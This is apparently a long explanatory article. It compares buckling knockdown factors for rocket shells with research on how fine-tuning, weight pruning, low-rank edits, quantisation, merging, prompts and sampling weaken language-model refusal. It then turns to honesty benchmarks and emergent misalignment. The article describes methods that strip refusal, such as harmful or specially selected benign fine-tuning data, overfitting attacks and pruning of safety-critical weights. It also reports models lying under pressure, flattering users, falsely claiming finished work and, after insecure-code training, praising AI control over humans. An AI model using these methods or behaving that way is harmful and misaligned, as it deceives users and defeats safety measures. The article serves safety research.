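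Engineers measure the flaws of shells made in the same way and put them into a detailed computer simulation, along with features such as ribs and welds. They then test a few real shells to check the simulation. NASA generally recommends that it predict the buckling load to within 10%, and also reproduce how the wall deforms and roughly where buckling starts. This guards against a simulation that gets the load right for the wrong reasons. Once the engineers have validated the simulation, they use it in place of further tests to calculate factors for a range of similar designs:

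Γ = Γ₁ × Γ₂ = (P_detail/P_classical) × (P_real/P_detail)

P_classical is the buckling load from the simple formula. P_detail comes from a standard buckling calculation that includes ribs and welds but no flaws, and P_real comes from the full simulation with flaws. Γ₁ is P_detail/P_classical and Γ₂ is P_real/P_detail, so if these were 0.9 and 0.8, the overall factor would be 0.72. Splitting the factor prevents engineers from counting the same weakness twice. Early in the design, they multiply the classical load by both factors. Once they have a detailed model, they need only Γ₂. After building and measuring a prototype, they can put its actual shape into the simulation and keep a smaller correction for uneven loading.

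NASA describes a trial of this method on a simulated design for a ribbed metal cylinder 8.4 metres across. The simple formula, the detailed model and the full simulation gave design loads within 4% of one another after the engineers applied the appropriate factors. This agreement shows that the factors are consistent with the simulation, but it does not independently test the cylinder's strength.

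Engineers analysed the Space Shuttle's solid rocket booster cases using their measured shape and compared the results with a full-scale buckling test. The resulting design was lighter than the old factor would have allowed and still had a positive safety margin. It also let the Shuttle stay on the launch pad in stronger winds.

Despite such successes, few projects have adopted these methods. They take a lot of time and expertise, and the old factors are easy to use and have a good record. For a new kind of shell, which has no measured signature, NASA allows designers to use the worst flaw expected from an earlier structure if they keep the same manufacturing process or use one derived from it, and to update the calculation when they can measure the new shell. Wagner (2025) notes in *Structured chaos* that buckling has long seemed unpredictable, particularly where engineers do not know the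 relevant signatures. A change in the manufacturing process can bring back that uncertainty, because it may leave flaws that the earlier measurements did not include.

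## How little fine-tuning does it take to weaken refusal?

Unlike a shell, which gets most of its flaws during manufacture, a language model often changes after its developer has finished it, because other people fine-tune it for their own purposes. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can fine-tune them. OpenAI has offered fine-tuning as a paid service, in which customers upload examples but never see the weights. Experiments since 2023 show that models fine-tuned in either way often stop refusing harmful requests, which the people fine-tuning them may not expect. How much refusal weakens depends heavily on the examples and the training settings.

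### Ten harmful examples

The first widely cited results came from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and the harmful-compliance rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

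Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, for five epochs (passes through the data), raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 50.0%. None of the ten requests appeared in the test, so the models had not just memorised particular answers. OpenAI charged less than 20 cents for the GPT-3.5 Turbo run. The Llama run took only five gradient steps, because all ten examples fitted into one batch. With 50 examples, Llama's rate reached 80.3%, and using 100 did not raise it further.

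Later studies found similar results in newer models. In *Attack via Overfitting*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) fine-tuned ten models on explicitly harmful examples, after which each complied with at least 95% of the AdvBench requests. In Asif and Amiri's ten-example stress test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusals fell quickly with both LoRA and a method that freezes the original weights and trains small edits to the model's internal activations.

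Another of Qi and colleagues' results has replicated less reliably. They fine-tuned Llama on ten examples that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to put obedience first, which raised its rate from 0% to 72.1%. When Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got 78% with the examples in the original order and as little as 8% after shuffling them.

### Ordinary training data

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. One epoch of Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect. They used the officially recommended settings for Llama, so a careful customer would have got roughly the same result. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected.

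The Alpaca run did only a third as much damage to Llama as the ten harmful examples. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples, so one epoch took roughly 400 steps at the batch size used. AdamW, the training algorithm, moves each weight by at most about the learning rate (the step size) in one step. Five steps on harmful data could therefore have moved a weight by up to about 0.00025, and 400 steps on Alpaca by up to about 0.008. Many of the 400 steps probably cancelled out, so the true distances are unknown. But the Alpaca run could have moved the weights some 30 times as far and still did less damage, which suggests that the direction in which the weights moved mattered more than how far they moved.

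Fraser and colleagues tested ordinary data more systematically. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on equal-sized samples of Alpaca and Dolly, using LoRA and five random seeds. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset. With further epochs, it rose more or stayed at the higher level.

They then kept the same questions but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. Training on these did little harm, and one epoch of training on the Dolly version made the model slightly safer. Training alone therefore doesn't explain the loss, which depends on how the new answers differ, in content or form, from those the model would already give.

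### Which harmless examples do the damage?

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the most damaging examples in Alpaca. They calculated the gradient each example would produce in Llama-2-7B-Chat and gave the highest rank to examples whose gradients were most like those of harmful answers and least like those of refusals. They then fine-tuned the model for 25 steps on different sets of 100 examples and tested it on AdvBench requests. The original model complied with none of the requests. It complied with 13.0% after training on 100 random examples and 66.5% after training on the 100 highest-ranked ones, about the same as after training on 100 explicitly harmful examples (65.8%). After training on the 100 lowest-ranked examples, it complied with 3.8%.

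Many of the highest-ranked examples asked for lists or calculations. Fine-tuning on 100 random math examples from Alpaca gave a rate of 56.3%. When He and colleagues rewrote the answers to 100 random questions as lists, the rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Someone checking either set for dangerous topics would have found nothing wrong.

The same ranking can also make fine-tuning safer. Fine-tuning on the 100 highest-ranked school mathematics problems led to a harmful-compliance rate of 53.4%, compared with 19.4% for the 100 lowest-ranked. Accuracy on new problems was similar, at 21.0% and 19.2%. The Alpaca ranking carried over to other models, but less strongly. In Gemma-7B, the highest-ranked examples led to a harmful-compliance rate of 48.8%, compared with 34.2% for random ones.

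In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for outliers among benign examples, meaning examples that individually produce an unusually large gradient. This method needs no harmful examples for comparison. Their first selection was mostly very short answers, and a model trained on these replied in a word or two, which limited the harm it could do, so they adjusted the selection to favour longer answers. On Qi and colleagues' test, Llama-2-7B-Chat's average harmfulness score was 1.18 out of 5 before training. It rose to 3.47 after training on 100 outliers from Alpaca and 3.71 after training on 100 from Dolly. Training on random examples hardly changed the score (1.13 and 1.21).

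Xie and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on only ten harmless examples. The models then complied with an average of 94.8% of AdvBench requests, and each complied with at least 92%. This depended on a deliberate first stage that overfitted the model, training it so heavily on a few examples that its behaviour on everything else was distorted. Without that stage, Llama-2-7b complied with only 4.4% of requests. The result is a serious problem for companies that screen customers' training data, because the examples look entirely innocent. It is much weaker evidence about accidental loss of refusal, since few customers would train a model this way by accident.

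### Models trained on drunken messages

In *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026) fine-tuned several models for one epoch on about 57,000 messages that people had posted online while drunk or apparently drunk, using LoRA for the open models. This was not a small perturbation in terms of data. After fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B complied with 51% of 100 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B with 63%, Mistral-7B with 74% and GPT-4 with 41%.

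Their results tables give no rate for the unchanged models answering the plain requests, so the size of the increase is uncertain. It was probably large for Llama-2, because a well-known handwritten jailbreak prompt (one meant to get round refusals) never worked on the original model. The judge was also lenient, counting any response that showed willingness and gave some seemingly related information, even if it was incoherent.

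It is less clear how much the drunken language contributed. Shetty and colleagues also fine-tuned the open models on ordinary dialogue with added typing errors. The rates were 40% for Llama-2, 50% for Llama-3.1 and 85% for Mistral, so the typing errors did less damage than the drunken messages in two models and more in the third. With only 100 requests, the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about seven points, so gaps of 11 to 13 points in both directions are weak evidence for a special effect of drunken language. Removing the messages that a classifier flagged as toxic did not reduce the damage overall. In Llama-3.1 and Mistral, telling the model to act drunk, with no fine-tuning, produced higher rates (76% and 90%) than fine-tuning did.

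### How much do repeated runs differ?

Most of these experiments report at most a few runs, and repeated runs can differ a lot. Fraser and colleagues separated two sources of this variation. One is the random seed used in training, which changed one model's score by nine points. The other is the test, because models normally choose their words partly at random. Across five repeats of the same test on the same model, scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals, so fine-tuning made the models' safety harder to measure as well as reducing it.

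Short runs can vary even more. When He and colleagues used five seeds to train on their 100 highest-ranked Dolly examples, the rate averaged 53.3%, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points. A single run could easily have given 35% or 70%.

Nominally identical shells also fail at very different loads, because each has its own small flaws. Similarly, the seed changes the outcome of fine-tuning, though nobody chose it for its effect on safety. The comparison is looser in other respects, since a researcher can reuse a recorded seed but a manufacturer can't reproduce an accidental flaw. Part of the scatter in safety scores also comes from the test itself, and repeating the test can average that part out. Engineers base their knockdown factors on the weakest shells tested. By the same logic, a cautious developer should care more about the worst run than the average, but five seeds give only a rough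 idea of how bad the worst could be.

The measured compliance rate also depends on the evaluator. After He et al. fine-tuned a model on 100 explicitly harmful examples, it complied with 65.8% of requests according to GPT-3.5, which gave no credit for vague answers, and 95.3% according to a program that searched for refusal phrases.

### Do careful settings prevent the damage?

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the loss of safety to aggressive optimiser settings. Other experiments at least partly support this. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate for Alpaca from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and used smaller batches, the damage to safety generally increased. Guan and colleagues found that harmfulness levelled off at learning rates above 0.00005, and they suggest a lower rate as a simple precaution.

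In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest effect of training method. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on random examples from Alpaca, either changing all the weights or using LoRA. They measured harmful compliance on Qi and colleagues' test and general knowledge on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model and method | Harmful compliance: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU score: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
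|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

With LoRA, 100 ordinary examples did no measurable harm to either model. Changing all the weights destroyed most refusals but also damaged the models in other ways. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored barely better than guessing on MMLU. No competent developer would release that model, so its loss of refusal is weak evidence about normal practice. Guan and colleagues also found a loss of capability. Training on 100 random examples left Llama-2's refusals intact but cut its score on a test of general ability from 5.4 to 3.6 with Alpaca and 2.9 with Dolly. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be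 Grounded in Capability* argues that research on fine-tuning and safety often neglects such losses.

Llama with LoRA is the more worrying case in the table. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary examples, its MMLU score had fallen by only three points, but it complied with 44.8% of harmful requests. A developer who checked only general ability would think the run had gone well. Qwen did much better under the same settings, so a safe result with one model does not guarantee the same for another.

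A perfect score before fine-tuning does not guarantee refusal afterwards either. Guo and colleagues gave copies of both models extra safety training until they complied with none of the test requests. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples with all weights changed, the Llama copy trained on 256 safety examples complied with 85.7% of the requests, more than the standard model. With LoRA, it complied with 24.5%. A copy trained on about 10,000 safety examples complied less often, with 59.6% when all weights were changed and 11.0% with LoRA.

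Training settings do not explain all the differences between studies. He and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both fine-tuned all the weights, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. After training on 100 random examples, Llama-2 complied with 13.0% of requests in the first study, and Llama-3.1 complied with 75.4% in the second. The studies used different tests and judges, which may account for some of the gap. Choosing safer examples also helped less in the newer model. When Guo and colleagues used He and colleagues' method to pick the 100 least damaging examples, Llama-3.1 still complied with 52.7% of requests.

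Explicitly harmful examples can severely weaken refusal even without extreme training settings. Refusal collapsed in GPT-3.5 Turbo, although OpenAI's service let Qi and colleagues choose only the number of epochs. Large ordinary datasets also caused a moderate loss of refusal, both with Meta's recommended settings and in Fraser and colleagues' LoRA runs at the same low learning rate. The claim that a hundred random harmless examples are enough has much weaker support. It holds for some models when training changes all the weights at a fairly high learning rate, but it failed in both standard models with LoRA.

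### Do small open models stand for frontier ones?

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 1 to 8 billion weights, which are cheap to train. Size alone does not seem to protect a model. Guan and colleagues found that LoRA fine-tuning on outliers chosen with the 7-billion-weight Llama-2 also weakened the 70-billion-weight version. Fraser and colleagues cite Lermen and Rogers-Smith (2024), who fine-tuned Llama 2 models of up to 70 billion weights on harmful data. These models refused only about 1% of unsafe instructions, down from 100%.

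More capable models can be more or less vulnerable, depending on the perturbation. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the shuffled obedience examples gave a rate of 50% in Llama-2-7b but only 16% in GPT-4.1. Training on harmful text disguised by a cipher failed almost completely in the weaker models, most of which could not master the cipher, but reached 72% in GPT-4.1.

A company's fine-tuning service can also include safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's safety checks blocked Shetty and colleagues from training GPT-3.5 on drunken messages, though they could train GPT-4. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly, its harmfulness score fell below that of the original. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards during or after training, in which case they measured the service and not just the model. Using a different test, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini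 complied with 36.5% of harmful requests after training on Alpaca.

None of these experiments used a leading model of late 2026. Guo and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to much larger models. The strongest evidence that they might comes from fine-tuning on explicitly harmful data, where GPT-4.1 (98.5%) did no better than Llama-2-7b (96.2%). The evidence for ordinary data is weaker, because outsiders can fine-tune a closed model only through its maker's service, and the maker can change the safeguards at any time.

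## Which small weight edits and prompt changes weaken refusal, and which do not?

People also change models without fine-tuning them, by rounding the weights to save memory, deleting some of the weights, averaging two models together, or running the same model with different instructions and settings. Most small changes of this kind barely affect refusal, but a few affect it a lot. As with fine-tuning, the effect depends less on the size of a change than on which weights change and in which direction.

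### Deleting a few selected weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored each weight in two Llama-2 chat models twice, once for its importance to refusals and once for its importance to ordinary answers. They then set to zero the weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Zeroing 2.4% of the weights in the 7-billion-weight model raised its compliance with 100 plain AdvBench requests from about zero to 92%. Zeroing less than 1% raised compliance to only 6% to 21%.

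The larger edit also lowered the model's average accuracy on six tests of general ability from 58% to 51%. Guessing would score about 38%, because three of the tests have only two possible answers and the rest have about four. The model therefore lost about a third of its margin over guessing, though Wei and colleagues treat the loss as mild. The scoring program also counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so garbled answers may have inflated the measured compliance rate.

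Another of their edits is stronger evidence. It changed each weight matrix by an update of rank at most 6, out of a possible 4,096. Compliance rose to 71%, while accuracy stayed at about 58%.

When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights that mattered least for refusals from the same model, its compliance with plain harmful requests stayed near zero even after more than half of the weights were gone. Random deletion did more damage. Removing 10% of the weights at random noticeably weakened refusal, but it also cut accuracy below 50%, so the damage was not specific to refusal. This was four times as many weights as the selected edit removed, so the result does not show what a random deletion of the same size as that edit would do.

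Freezing the weights most important for refusal did not preserve it during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues froze 48% of the weights, starting with the most important, and trained the rest on 50 Alpaca examples. The model then complied with 91% of requests, the same rate as when no weights were frozen.

### Random noise and the safety basin

Peng and colleagues found that refusal survives random changes to the weights up to a point and then collapses. They call the region where it survives the safety basin. General ability had no such basin and declined gradually as the noise grew. They tested 20 steps along each direction, up to half of each layer's norm either way, so neighbouring tests were about 5% of the norm apart. When refusal collapses between two neighbouring tests, the edge of the basin could be anywhere between them.

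Their summary measure, VISAGE, averages how far the harmful-compliance rate stays below its maximum:

VISAGE = average of 100 − S(α), for α between −0.5 and 0.5, where S(α) < 100

Here α is the distance moved, as a fraction of each layer's norm, and S(α) is the percentage of 80 AdvBench requests that the model answers at that distance. Peng and colleagues averaged the result over three random directions. Llama-3-8B scored 90.4, Llama-2-7B 85.3 and Mistral-7B (version 0.2) 82.0. Vicuna-7B (version 1.5) scored 73.3 in one of their tables and 77.4 in another. The unchanged models differed little, each complying with between 0.2% and 2.5% of the full AdvBench list.

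As written, the VISAGE formula leaves out every point at which the model answers all the requests, so it does not measure how wide the basin is. A model that refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and nothing beyond would score 100, and so would one that refuses everything up to 0.4 and nothing beyond. *AsFT* (2025) instead defines the basin as the region in which the compliance rate stays below a chosen limit. The width of that region would give the failure threshold for random changes.

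Peng and colleagues suggest that VISAGE predicts how well refusal survives fine-tuning. Llama-2 had a higher score than Vicuna and complied slightly less often after training on ten harmful examples (85.2% against 89.2%). A four-point gap between two models is weak support for this claim. Their plots are more useful, because they help explain why fine-tuning differs from noise. Each epoch of training on 100 harmful examples moved Llama-2 further from its starting point, until it left the basin.

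Random noise in the weights can make a model safer against some attacks. Four ready-made jailbreak prompts worked on the original Llama-2 but much less well on some slightly perturbed copies, probably because the prompts were fitted to the original weights.

### Which parts of the network carry refusal?

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested which part carries refusal. They copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, then counted how often it refused requests that the first model refused and the second had originally answered.

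In the largest test, copying all the MLP weights made the model refuse 61 of 100 harmful requests, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. The model also refused 33 of 100 harmless requests with the MLP weights, compared with 2 with the attention weights. Smaller tests on a second pair of models showed the same pattern. But copying the MLPs also meant copying more weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the second pair, the MLPs hold about four times as many weights as attention does, which could account for some of the difference.

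Zong and colleagues also conclude that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network, around layers 8 to 11, but the evidence for this is weaker. Those layers' MLP weights transferred more refusals than any other four-layer block, but only 13 out of 100, and layers 20 to 23 transferred 11. Copying five whole layers produced 8 refusals whether the layers came from the start, middle or end of the network. In the second pair of models, no single block produced more than 2 refusals out of 30. Refusal in these models seems to depend on many blocks working together, even if some contribute more than others.

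### Rounding, pruning and merging

Most people who edit a model's weights want to make it smaller, faster or better at several tasks, not to weaken refusal. These edits are the nearest counterpart to manufacturing flaws in a shell.

The most common small weight edit is quantisation, which rounds weights to fewer bits. A 4-bit copy rounds each weight to one of 16 values and takes up about a quarter of the original's memory. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. They included versions in GGUF, a family of formats that many programs use to run models on personal computers. According to a model judge, no GGUF version with 4 or more bits changed the refusal rate by more than 3 percentage points, but one 2-bit version changed it by 16.

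These results depend on more than the number of bits. AWQ and GPTQ also round weights to 4 bits, but they use sample text to decide how. Their largest changes in refusal were 57 and 51 points. In seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions, refusal fell by at least 10 points while a measure of text quality fell by no more than 2, so a developer who checked only quality could easily have approved them. That measure may be crude, however. It compares the model's text with a reference text, and it rose by 8 points in the version that lost the most refusals.

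*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) finds that rounding can also make a model refuse more. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. On 400 harmful requests written as jailbreaks, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8%, down from 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Rounding had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B in a different test, where the reply already began with a few compliant words. The 4-bit copy went on to give harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

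The two studies even got different results for the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ cut its refusals of plain requests by more than 20 points. Kaya found no clear change in compliance with disguised requests under AWQ, and a slight drop under GPTQ. The studies used different requests and different quantized copies of the model, and two programs can round the same weights differently. Both found little effect from the same 4-bit GGUF format, but someone who knows only that a model is "4-bit" can't infer much about its refusals.

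Pruning, which deletes weights to save memory or time, has equally varied effects. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) deleted half the weights of Llama-2-7B. Compliance with plain requests rose from 16% to 17% when they kept the weights that contribute most to each layer's output, and to 60% when they deleted the smallest weights. Deleting certain weights can also strengthen refusal. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that pruning designed for this purpose raised refusals from 55.7% to 93.2% on one set of requests.

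Removing layers can damage a model's mathematical ability more than its refusal. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed two to seven whole layers from four models with 1 to 2 billion weights. Their safety score counts refusing unsafe requests and answering harmless ones equally, so a model that refused at random would score 50%. The pruned models kept 29% to 64% of their lead over that baseline, but no more than 7% of their mathematics scores.

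Merging combines the weights of several models without further training, and its effect on refusal depends mainly on which models are merged. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), merged pairs of Llama-2 models fine-tuned for different tasks still refused essentially all plain AdvBench requests. But in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), merging safety-trained models back towards their base models lowered their scores on a test of toxic language towards the base models' scores.

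Merging two models can preserve one model's behaviour more than the other's. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) combined a model trained to refuse everything with one trained to classify text. The merged models kept refusing but lost most of their classification skill. Refusal training had changed each layer's weights four to five times as much as classification training had, so it dominated the merge.

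### System prompts, templates and spelling

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's first message. Peng and colleagues recalculated VISAGE with several of them:

| Model | Default prompt | No system prompt | Role-play prompt | Llama-2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85.3 | 80.7 | 86.6 | 85.3 |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.1 | 74.1 | 20.8 | 52.7 | 85.7 |
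| Mistral-7B, version 0.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| Vicuna-7B, version 1.3 | 82.0 | 56.1 | 77.1 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna-7B, version 1.5 | 77.4 | 73.6 | 81.6 | 81.6 |

Removing the default prompt lowered every VISAGE score, by 4 to 53 points. Peng and colleagues write that Llama-2's prompt, which explicitly mentions safety, helps across models, but their figures include two exceptions, Mistral 0.2 and Vicuna 1.3. VISAGE averages over models with perturbed weights, so it does not isolate a prompt's effect on the unchanged model.

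A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the model's reply. Chhabra and Khalili sampled five answers to each of 100 harmful requests, with and without these markers. Llama-2 complied 0.6% of the time with the markers and 27% without them. Llama-3 was hardly affected, complying 5.4% of the time with them and 4.6% without. The difference suggests that sensitivity to the template is not inevitable.

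Changing the template can also distort the scoring. When Peng and colleagues used Llama-2's chat template with the base model, the model responded to some requests by repeating the system prompt, which the scoring program wrongly counted as a refusal.

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) found that random changes to a prompt's characters could also make several open models more likely to comply. A change in meaning need not be the cause, since people can usually still understand a misspelt request.

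### How often does the same request get a different answer?

A model may answer the same request differently even if nobody changes the weights or the prompt, because most chat systems choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick less likely words, and at temperature 0 they always pick the most likely one.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

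The share was smaller when only the seed changed. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of requests received more than one label across the five seeds. At temperature 0, where the answers should in theory have been identical, the share was still 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes these cases to tiny differences in the processor's arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge, so not every changed label reflects a real change in the model's behaviour.

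Many of the changes were also milder than a switch from refusal to full compliance, because a move to or from a partial answer counted too. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89% of them, no label applied to 16 or more of the 20 answers, compared with 22% of requests about hacking. Zhou and colleagues repeated 370 requests five times and found none that went from safe to unsafe. Their stricter definition of a change may explain much of the difference, although they also used different models and requests.

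Less consistent answers are not always more harmful on average. In Larsen's experiment, the full compliance rate was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average harmfulness of their Llama-based models but had no clear effect on their Mistral-based models.

Small weight edits can also change individual answers while leaving the overall rate about the same. Kaya compared three models with their 8-bit copies, whose general ability was almost unchanged. The judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of requests, but about as many answers became safer as became more harmful. A few changed answers are therefore weak evidence that an edit has weakened refusal.

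### Do random changes of the same size have the same effect?

Kaya also tested whether 4-bit rounding affects refusal because of the size of the errors or their particular pattern. For the two models whose behaviour had changed, Kaya replaced the rounding error with six random errors of the same size. Three shuffled the real errors among neighbouring weights, and three used random noise. Another version reversed the sign of every real error, which moved the weights equally far in the opposite direction. The table gives the change in compliance, in percentage points, as scored by a model judge.

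| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Ordinary rounding to 4 bits | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Random errors of the same size, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4-bit rounding error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| 4-bit rounding with AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| 4-bit rounding in a GGUF format | −1.2 | +2.5 |

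The random errors had almost no effect on average, so an error's size alone does not explain the results. Reversing the error reversed the direction of the estimated change, although neither reversed result was statistically significant by itself. The size of the Qwen effect is uncertain. When Kaya labelled a sample of the answers by hand, the estimated increase was 19.4 points, with a plausible range of 6 to 33.

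Individual results varied a good deal around the average. In Llama, the six random errors changed compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, and the three shuffled ones averaged −4.8, nearly half the effect of real rounding. Someone who tried only one random error could have concluded that noise makes the model safer or more dangerous, depending on which error they tried.

Kaya then scaled the real rounding error up and down. The effect grew roughly in proportion to the error, with no safe region around the original weights. Half the error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points but barely changed its predictions of ordinary text.

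This is compatible with the safety basin, which Peng and colleagues found by moving the weights in random directions. If the weights in each rounding group follow a bell curve, this kind of 4-bit rounding moves a layer by roughly 9% of its norm, or 0.09 on their scale. The effects of random errors of that size on refusal mostly cancel out, but those of a particular error of the same size may not.

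The rounding error is still not a worst case, because nobody chose it for its effect on refusal. Wei and colleagues chose their edits for that effect, which was far larger. But they measured the size of each edit by the number of weights deleted or the rank of the update, not by distance, so their results can't be compared with Kaya's on the same scale.

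## Does honesty collapse in the same way as refusal?

Studies of small changes to a model have mostly measured refusal, which a judge can score from a single answer. Measuring honesty takes at least two answers, one to show what the model takes to be true and one given under pressure, and few studies of perturbed models collect both. The results are patchier than those for refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusal but has not clearly made models less honest.

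### How a benchmark identifies a lie

MASK, the benchmark from Ren and colleagues, compares a model's statement under pressure with its answers to neutral questions about the same claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model answers the main neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no claims, also answers two related questions. If these answers conflict, the model has no settled belief, so its statement cannot count as a lie. Otherwise, a second language model identifies what the statement and the neutral answers assert, and a program checks whether they match.

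Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4% of them. When they later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its answer matched the verdict in 83.6% of cases. This agreement is high enough to show that many models lie under pressure, but errors in the automatic verdicts could account for a change of a few percentage points after a perturbation.

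The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so evasive answers and unsettled beliefs count as honest. On Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard based on 500 unpublished questions, these two categories make up about 25% to 35% of responses. A perturbation that confused a model could therefore raise its score. In about 27% of the leaderboard's questions, the prompt supplies the fact, and nobody checks whether the model believes it.

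In early 2025, Ren and colleagues found lie rates from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Honesty scores on the MASK leaderboard range from about 42% to 96%. Changing a model's settings can affect its score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72% normally and 82% when it reasoned before answering, but OpenAI's o3-mini scored between 47% and 50% at all three levels of reasoning effort. The honesty scores for these two models date from September 2025 or earlier, since they appear in Scale AI's *MASK*, a copy of the leaderboard from that month.

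Newer results come mainly from developers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on an Anthropic report from April 2026, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a lower honesty rate than for other Claude models since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt asked it to, Mythos 5.1 was more likely to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its written reasoning described these claims as false but low-harm.

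In Anthropic's audit of simulated conversations, however, the same model flattered users less than earlier models and less often claimed to have finished work that it hadn't. So a model can become more willing to write falsehoods when instructed while misleading its users less.

Writing a conspiracy theory on request may also be role-play rather than lying. MASK excludes obvious fiction, but it builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios and does not test for it separately. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post previewing tests of seven newer models, lists separating deceptiveness from role-play as future work. It reports, without giving figures, that most of the seven fit the earlier trend of larger models being less honest, but two were much more honest than the trend predicts.

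Training can also change the score. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which uses MASK, reports that training the model to be honest reduced its lying.

Tests of factual knowledge cannot settle this question. Anthropic also used AA-Omniscience, a quiz that the model takes without looking anything up. Mythos 5.1 answered more questions than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its accuracy and willingness to guess changed, which could happen without any change in honesty.

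### Narrow training, broad effects

The best-known evidence that a narrow change can spread is emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad example changes a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in Nature, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples where the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't warn the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for AI control over humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

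In one control condition, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. In another, models trained on the same insecure code showed little if any misalignment when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The misalignment therefore depended on the apparent intent behind the insecure code, not just on the code itself.

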